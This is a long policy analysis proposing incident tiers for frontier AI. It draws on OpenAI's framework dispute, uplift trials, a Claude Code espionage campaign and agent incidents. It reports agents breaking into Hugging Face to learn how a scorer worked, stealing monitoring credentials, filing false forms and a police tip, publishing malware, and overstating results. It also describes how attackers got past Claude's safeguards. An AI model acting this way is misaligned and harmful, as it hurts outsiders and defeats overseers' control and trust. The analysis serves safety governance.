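OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and the safeguards they require. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, meaning it might remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

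According to the Midas Project, the High level should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in this case against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needs those safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The dispute therefore turned on a single condition:

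- on the critics' reading, High hacking ability is enough to require the safeguards;
- on OpenAI's reading, the model must have both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy.

OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and explained what it had meant in the system card, which it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

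OpenAI's reading depends entirely on long-range autonomy, which the company had no robust way to measure. It used substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, and concluded that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, the outside testing firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

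OpenAI also used opposite defaults for the two conditions. It treated the hacking ability as High without definitive evidence because it could not rule that out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had not seen enough evidence for it. If OpenAI had used the cautious default for both, it would probably have been required to have the safeguards in place even on its own reading.

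However, an AI developer's broken commitment is a containment failure only when the missing safeguard was a barrier between the model and the people or systems it could harm. Similarly, a refinery that starts a unit without finishing its paperwork shows poor discipline, but nothing has escaped.

| Broken commitment | Illustrative tier |
|---|---|
| The developer runs every test and safeguard but publishes its safety report late | 4 |
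| The developer releases a model before a required test, and the model later passes | 3 |
| A required safeguard is missing, but another barrier does the same job | 3 |
| A moderately dangerous model goes into use without a required barrier, and nothing replaces it | 2 |
| A model in the most dangerous class goes into use without a required barrier, and nothing replaces it | 1 |

If a model would have failed a test that the developer skipped, the event moves to one of the lower rows, depending on which barriers were in place.

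On this scale, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would probably not be a Tier 1 event. It would be Tier 2 if the critics are right and no event if OpenAI is right. OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse by customers, the disputed safeguards mainly concerned the company's internal use of the model, and High is the lower of the framework's two levels. A court could therefore find that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks, without implying that the release was a Tier 1 event. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

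The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out to Fortune that the models responsible had operated independently for days. He asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's extra condition seemed to have been met.

### How vague wording lets a developer define an event away

The break-in also raised the question of whether the July models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had done so, but noted that the phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI could argue that they had not shown they could exploit the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker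 control of a computer's operating system.

The other way for a model to reach Critical is to devise and carry out an entirely new strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This criterion doesn't depend on severity, but people can still dispute whether the strategy was new and the target well defended. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the standard. If a company can decide that a model falls just short of Critical, it has no duty to halt, and continuing would not count as a broken commitment.

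OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

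The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, the scoring involves judgement, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. But a Tier 1 rule depends on wording, because if a company promises only to consider pausing, nobody can show that it broke its promise by carrying on.

A Tier 1 rule could limit this by judging each release against the framework in force on the day of release. Any clarification would apply only from the next model onwards, much as a change to RP 754's thresholds does not alter how a fire from the previous year is classified. Reviewers could also interpret ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. Under that approach, OpenAI could still have added its autonomy condition, but the condition would not have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

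A strict reading penalises companies that make detailed promises and spares those that promise little. Johnston complained that SB 53 basically requires a developer to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A developer that worries about violations can choose a plan that commits it to less. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

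A Tier 1 rule therefore needs, in addition to company frameworks, a minimum set of barriers for each hazard class that applies whatever a developer has promised. Existing practice could supply much of this set. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices is already in some company's framework, so it would be hard to argue that they are all impractical.

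### Internal use beyond what was approved

Unapproved internal use is easy to overlook because nothing has to leave the company. In a typical case, a team might take a model approved for writing code in a sandbox and give it the password to a live system. The team may have a good reason, but nobody has checked whether the barriers are strong enough for the new use.

By February, OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months. The monitoring covered all use of Codex through the company's standard software, but activity was reviewed only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The monitoring might also not have covered an engineer who connected the model to home-made software.

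Most unauthorised internal deployments belong in Tier 3, because the model stays inside the company and the failure is a lack of permission. An event could be Tier 2 if the model also had an unmonitored route to outside systems or to its own weights. For the most dangerous models, that combination could justify Tier 1 even if the model had not yet used the route. OpenAI's framework supports a stricter standard for these models, since it requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

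RP 754 sets stricter thresholds for indoor releases, which is a precedent for stricter rules on models used inside a developer. These models often have fewer restrictions than public ones and work closer to the weights and the training code, so the absence of a customer is not a reason to treat internal use more leniently.

Strict grading might slow research or tempt managers to approve everything in advance. Broad approval is acceptable if it lists the tools, permissions and monitoring involved, because a reviewer can then tell whether a team went beyond it. Approval merely for "research purposes" would let a company avoid counting internal events as easily as a vague framework does.

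### When a government orders a model withdrawn

Under RP 754, a release is Tier 1 if an official orders an evacuation, even as a precaution. The nearest AI counterpart came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic needed a licence to provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it switched both models off for everyone.

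Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model, and reach the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and unlocked those abilities in only one instance. Anthropic also believed that the technique would work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against.

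Under RP 754, an evacuation counts only if material has escaped. By analogy, an official order should not be enough on its own to trigger Tier 1, even though it has the advantage that the developer does not control it. The public evidence from June shows that a bypass existed, not that anyone had used it to get dangerous help. A bypass that only testers have tried is a weakness in a barrier, which belongs in Tier 3. On what is publicly known, the order would not have made this a Tier 1 event.

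It is also unclear what the government was trying to contain. Lawfare notes that whether export controls apply depends on whether they are meant to cover the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, or access to the model. In June the alleged weakness was in the safeguards on outputs, but the order restricted access. It also applied only to foreigners, whereas an evacuation protects everyone near the leak.

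Such orders can also be political. A fire chief who orders an evacuation around a refinery usually has no dispute with its operator, but the Trump administration had a public dispute with Anthropic. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them from being used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

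The government's conduct made the suspicion hard to dispel. It did not publish the order or its reasons, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Anthropic's models had been singled out. The R Street Institute pointed out that an executive order from the same month had explicitly barred mandatory licensing of frontier models. Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), criticised the lack of a coherent legal framework governing when the government should use this power, or by what standard.

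There is also evidence that the concern was genuine. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its model as dangerous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first restored access for a list of trusted partners after determining that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards. The added safeguards suggest that there was a problem to fix, although a company that wanted its product back on sale would probably have added them anyway.

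A government order could trigger an investigation but not settle the classification by itself, which would avoid relying on officials' motives. The developer would record the order on the day it arrived, and an independent technical reviewer would establish whether anything had escaped. If something had, the order would make the event Tier 1, even if the official had issued it only as a precaution. Anthropic might accept a rule like this, since it has said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts".

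This is weaker than the industrial rule, because it lets the company dispute the event afterwards. The weaker rule is justified because frontier AI involves fewer companies and fewer officials. Refineries answer to many local officials, so one unreasonable evacuation order hardly affects the industry's statistics. One federal department could issue orders to every American frontier developer, and a single political order could make one company look far more dangerous than its few competitors.

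A government could also protect a developer it favours by issuing no order. RP 754 already deals with this, because an event that meets another trigger still counts without an evacuation. Under an AI version, the theft of a dangerous model would be Tier 1 whether or not officials reacted.

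## Hazardous help that reached users

Hazardous help is harder to classify than the theft of a model's weights, which the developer can investigate on its own computers. The user may be a paying customer with a valid account, and the only thing released is an answer. How much that answer matters depends on what the user could have done without it.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift compares two situations, only one of which actually happens. For a task such as growing a virus,

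uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it,

where a person without the model still has search engines, textbooks and videos. Researchers often report the ratio of the two chances instead of the difference.

A randomised trial can estimate both chances. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a real biology laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

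Of the 77 people with models, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may have helped with growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

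The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result is also weak evidence about current models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the task of assembling DNA. Of the 60 people with access to models who requested materials, only 29 tried a combination of DNA and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

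### Why an average cannot settle a single case

Suppose a developer learns that a user grew a virus after long conversations with its model. If 10 in 100 people would succeed without the model, a ratio of 1.4 means that 14 in 100 succeed with it. As long as the model never causes anyone to fail, 10 of those 14 would have succeeded anyway, and the model made the difference for the other four. In general, the share of successes that depended on the model is

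(R − 1) ÷ R,

where R is the ratio. This gives 29% for a ratio of 1.4 and 62% for 2.62, the top of the range. Nothing in the trial shows which four people needed the model. The assumption behind the formula is also doubtful here, because wrong advice may have caused some people to fail.

A long transcript is not good evidence of uplift either. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Real users also differ from the trial's beginners, since a trained virologist might need only one answer, to a question a beginner would not know to ask.

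Trials are more useful for deciding in advance which models and subjects need strict rules. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote mock plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased Amazon model and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans that people wrote with the model from the start and in plans that they revised with it.

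Only the radiological plans met this test of material uplift, although the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in similar shares of the radiological cases (68%) and the chemical ones (69%). Amazon strengthened the safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

This complicates SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to "expert-level assistance" with such weapons. That standard is practical because a reviewer can judge an answer's quality from a transcript, but the quality of an answer can differ from how much it helped.

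### Where Tier 1 should begin

A developer cannot measure uplift in a single case, so a Tier 1 rule has to use evidence that the developer might have. Dividing the event into four steps helps. The tiers here are illustrative and assume the most dangerous kind of content.

| Step | Evidence the developer may have | Tier if the event stops here |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard fails | Test results, records of a bypass | 3 |
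| Dangerous content reaches a user | The conversation, if the developer kept it | 2 |
| The recipient can use it and means to | Identity, stated aims, signs of equipment or materials | 1 |
| Harm follows | Usually nothing, unless a victim or the police get in touch | 1, with a higher severity score |

The third step is the best place to start Tier 1, although the evidence at that step is often poor. Starting at the second step would be closest to the industrial rule, which counts a large gas release even if nobody breathes it. But the danger of an answer depends on who receives it, so the top tier would be full of harmless events. Waiting for the fourth step would leave out most cases, because the developer rarely learns what a user did next.

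Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a filter blocked every request for help with a grant application proposing to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Because the filter worked, this would be Tier 3 at most. The researcher had reached Claude through a reselling platform, whose developer later built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

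In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked the work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. The researcher's group probably had samples of the virus, which was evidence of ability. But Anthropic later estimated that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, so the event would be Tier 2 at most.

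Two other researchers worked on toxins with little interference from the filter, which Anthropic had designed to keep beginners away from known weapons. No safeguard failed in these cases, even if the work could be misused. They resemble a permitted emission, and any fault lies in the decision about what to allow.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It also notes that people who state a malicious aim tend to be less sophisticated, because more capable people can hide theirs. A rule requiring proof of intent would therefore mostly catch people who were unlikely to succeed.

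A better rule would classify the event as Tier 1 if there were positive evidence that the user had either the ability or the intent to cause harm, and the developer could not rule out the other. Under this rule, helping an anonymous user with access to a dangerous virus would count if the model had supplied content of the most dangerous kind, but helping a vaccine laboratory whose identity and purpose the developer had checked would not.

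The developer should not be able to rule out a user's ability just because the user is a beginner. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports this, since more than half the people without access to a model learned to grow human cells. However, very few completed the whole sequence, so inexperience is still an obstacle.

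### The espionage campaign

Evidence about the recipient is sometimes much better. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

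The operators got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes.

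All four steps took place: the safeguard failed, the model supplied the help, the recipient was capable and hostile, and intruders took data from real victims. The campaign would have counted as a Tier 1 event under the illustrative rule even before Anthropic confirmed any theft. That matters because the company needed ten days to map the operation.

The state hacking group probably gained little skill, since it already knew how to break into computers and relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. But Anthropic measures uplift in cyber operations by speed, scale and depth, and by that standard a group that can attack 30 organisations with a fraction of the usual labour has gained a lot. A Tier 1 rule should count labour saved as well as knowledge gained.

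The case also shows why a transcript is unreliable evidence of harm. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. A reviewer who believed its reports would have counted too many successful intrusions. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may also have missed what the group did with other tools.

### The Grok images

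Investigators could put together the small pieces of the espionage campaign because they came from one customer. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced a large number of sexualised images for many users who were not working together.

From late December 2025, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok produced an average of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January. Later accounts mistakenly call this average a peak. The other leading websites for such images together averaged 79 an hour, according to TechSpot, so Grok was producing about 85 times as many.

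Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Decoder reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 3 million sexualised images in total, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. The figure for children is rough because it is extrapolated from 101 images in a sample of 20,000.

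Most of these images would score low on a scale built for disasters, however distressing they were for the people in them. Even one image of a child is serious, though, and should count without a large total. With the other images, unlike with biological help, the harm was public as soon as Grok posted them, and xAI, which runs Grok, did not have to guess what the recipient would do with them. But under a rule applied to one image at a time, they would never have qualified as Tier 1.

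### Grouping events and watching the rate

EU financial regulation already has a rule for adding up small incidents. Under *Article 8 Major incidents*, which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, repeated incidents can count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident.

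An AI version needs a strict definition of common cause, because "people misused the model" would group almost all events together. One workable test is whether a single fix would have prevented all the events. For most of the Grok images, that fix would have been a block on sexualised edits of real people's photographs. Those images would then count as one very large Tier 1 event, instead of three million events or none.

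Grouping works only if the severity scale covers the type of harm. Gomez and colleagues scored the Grok images against detailed descriptions of each severity level, and even the combined incident scored no higher than level 3 of 5 in any category. The scale did not cover distress or loss of dignity well, and it had no way to combine moderate scores from several categories. A Tier 1 rule could avoid this by counting the people affected as well as grading the harm to each.

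A second rule would cover changes in the rate of incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which covers medical devices, requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in certain incidents that are not individually serious. Manufacturers must specify in advance the method and observation period they will use to compare the actual rate with the rate they expected.

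Suppose a developer expects its filters to flag 100 harmful images a day. If the images are independent, the daily count typically varies by about √100 = 10. An alarm set at 130, which is 30 above the average, or three times that variation, would go off by chance on fewer than one day in 500. Real users copy one another, so counts would vary more and the developer would need to set the alarm from its own data.

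Such an alarm would probably have caught the Grok surge early. The number of images of all kinds rose to nearly 600,000 a day after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture of himself in a bikini, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, and at first only limited it to paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* (2026).

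Rate alarms are much worse at detecting harm that is high from the start or rises slowly. If half a million ChatGPT users a week already show signs of a mental health crisis, that number becomes the baseline and the alarm does not go off. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will in effect set their own baselines unless they first agree on common categories of harm. A fixed ceiling would help because a developer could not treat a rate above it as normal, however long it had lasted. An alarm should trigger a review, and the grouped event would become Tier 1 only if the review confirmed that its total harm was severe enough.

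### Information that is already public

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) excludes hazardous information from its definition of catastrophic risk if users could already find it in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Without the restriction on sources, each developer could defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

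Some exclusion of this kind is necessary, because otherwise a model could cause a reportable incident by repeating an encyclopedia page, even though this would give almost no uplift.

But help can give uplift even when every fact in it is public. In the Amazon study, participants without a model could search the internet, yet those with the model wrote materially better radiological plans. In the laboratory trial, people with models learned to grow cells about six days sooner, although the method is standard and both groups could watch videos of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models may reduce the time, skill and judgement needed to turn scattered information into a coherent plan.

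The exclusion's scope depends on what "substantially similar form" means. Nearly any answer might qualify if a reviewer checks each fact separately, but few would if the reviewer looks for a public source that offers the same plan, adapted to the same problem. The second reading is better because it matches how people benefit from a model. A Tier 1 rule could adopt it by requiring the developer to name a public source for the whole answer.

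### Whether a count punishes developers who look

A count of detected misuse depends on how hard the developer looks for it. Suppose two developers each have ten Tier 1 events a year. One detects 80% of them and reports eight, while the other detects 10% and reports one. The more careful developer appears eight times as dangerous, which gives it a reason to monitor less.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company that investigates misuse and publishes its findings can get bad press that a company that never investigated would avoid. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. After it published its biology cases, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* called the report the industry's first known "admission" of such misuse and said researchers had used the models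 to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had not found that they had.

A narrow top tier removes part of the problem, because most banned accounts would fall below it. Confidential reports and anonymous totals, which SB 53 already provides for, remove more of it. But anonymity prevents the public from comparing companies, and that comparison is one of the main reasons to have a Tier 1 count.

Another answer is to measure detection itself. Outside testers could plant realistic dangerous conversations in a developer's traffic and record what share its monitoring finds. An estimate of the true number is then

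events detected ÷ share of planted cases found.

For the two companies above, this gives 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, so the careful company no longer looks worse. The correction is less reliable in practice, because a single detected event is a weak basis for an estimate and real attackers may hide better than testers do. It also fails where the developer keeps no record of conversations. The platform in Anthropic's first biology case had used a service that kept no such record to hide what its customers asked.

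Mandatory reporting would help only in part. Gomez and colleagues argue for it because developers can see most hazardous events before anyone else and have the least incentive to report them. A duty to report would make a developer disclose what it finds, but the developer could still choose how hard to look. Monitoring therefore needs a minimum standard, just as risk assessments do. If the police or a victim discovered an event first, a Tier 1 rule could treat that as evidence that the developer had not met that standard.

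## Agent actions that affect outsiders

Unlike hazardous help, which a person asks for, an agent's effects on outsiders can be unintended, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude have since filed visa applications on a live government website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. These events vary widely in seriousness, but no standards body has specified which differences should decide an event's tier.

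### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because not every flaw can support an attack. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to use the board.

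The agents soon found a way to cheat, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts.

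### How the break-in developed

The first signs came months before the attack. Most of the early activity was on the internal server that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server, the earliest known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and create a repository on Hugging Face, using access tokens that people had left exposed online |
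| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the package server |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, rebuilds it and blocks the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents find another way to the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shares them |
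| 11 July | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's servers and, about 12 hours later, run commands on them |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents, and discloses this the next day |

The events of 26 May came from unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence that they were connected to the July attack. But they show that agents used other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

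The July agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some took on specialised roles. One handed out hundreds of assignments, while others recruited agents that were low on budget and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments for the group. On 11 July, after an agent posted a way into Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly took part.

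The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the findings to be useful and because they tended to help their peers. At least one agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong.

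### What the agents reached and who noticed

The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets at Hugging Face. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging, and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the company's software, but nobody accepted the proposal.

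*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. The known harm was the loss of private data and credentials, plus the work of rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring forensic specialists.

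OpenAI noticed its agents' role much later. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

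### The actions of 19 July

OpenAI's investigation began with different actions, which had no outside victim. On 19 July, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research computing systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model from the one that led the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator access to the package server using keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind.

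A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, Coordinated Universal Time. Most of the serious actions came afterwards:

- at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself;
- at 15:59, they gained full control of an underlying machine;
- by 17:00, they had taken over parts of the system that ran the test;
- at 17:34, they solved the challenge they had been working on.

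Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During the episode, agents also created connections that could have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

A rule limited to harm done to outsiders would not cover any of these actions. They matter because a developer's research systems help keep its agents away from everyone else. Agents that hold the credentials for a monitoring tool may be able to weaken the monitoring meant to catch them. OpenAI has not reported that its agents did so, but a Tier 1 rule should take into account what the stolen credentials could give access to.

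### Anthropic's disclosures

The actions Anthropic disclosed in October were much less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

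The visa applications belong to the second group. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents submitted 20 incomplete applications to the State Department after practice environments failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and reports that the government had processed none of them by the time they came to light.

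On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026), but left the name and contact fields empty. The site's records showed the tip marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, and the police learned of it only when the company notified them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

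Anthropic's earlier incidents fall between these cases and the Hugging Face break-in. In one of the three that Anthropic reported in July, Claude took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company Claude had not known existed. Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

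Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the original review of 141,006 runs had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another set of events in August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model tried to break into a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

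### Features that could separate the tiers

Six features distinguish these cases reasonably well, and for most of them a reviewer could find the answer in logs and written instructions.

| Feature | Hugging Face break-in | Malicious package | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent enter an outside system without permission? | Yes | Yes | No, it used a public form | No, it used a public form |
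| What had the developer asked for? | An attack on assigned test software | An attack on a fictional company | Work that should have stopped before submission | Example tasks on random web pages |
| Did it persist after a block? | Yes, it defeated several controls | Yes, it worked around obstacles to publishing | Yes, it went ahead after practice sites failed | No block reported |
| How long before the developer noticed? | 9 days | Less than 4 months | Unclear, but the first was in May | More than 2 months |
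| Could anyone undo it? | Only partly | Only partly | Yes | Yes |
| How sensitive was the target? | A platform that many AI developers rely on | A security company, by accident | A government visa system | A murder investigation |

**Unauthorised entry** is the clearest dividing line because it separates the break-in from the forms, and the owner of a system can usually confirm whether an agent had permission to be there. Entry alone would be too low a threshold for Tier 1, so a rule also has to account for how far the agent got. Claude's use of a basic flaw to run commands on a server was also unauthorised entry, yet Anthropic considers it much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

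The definition of a Tier 1 event should not require unauthorized access. An agent that sent 10,000 plausible tips through a public police form could disrupt investigations without breaking into anything. For actions through public channels, the rule would need to be based on the number of actions and the people they affected.

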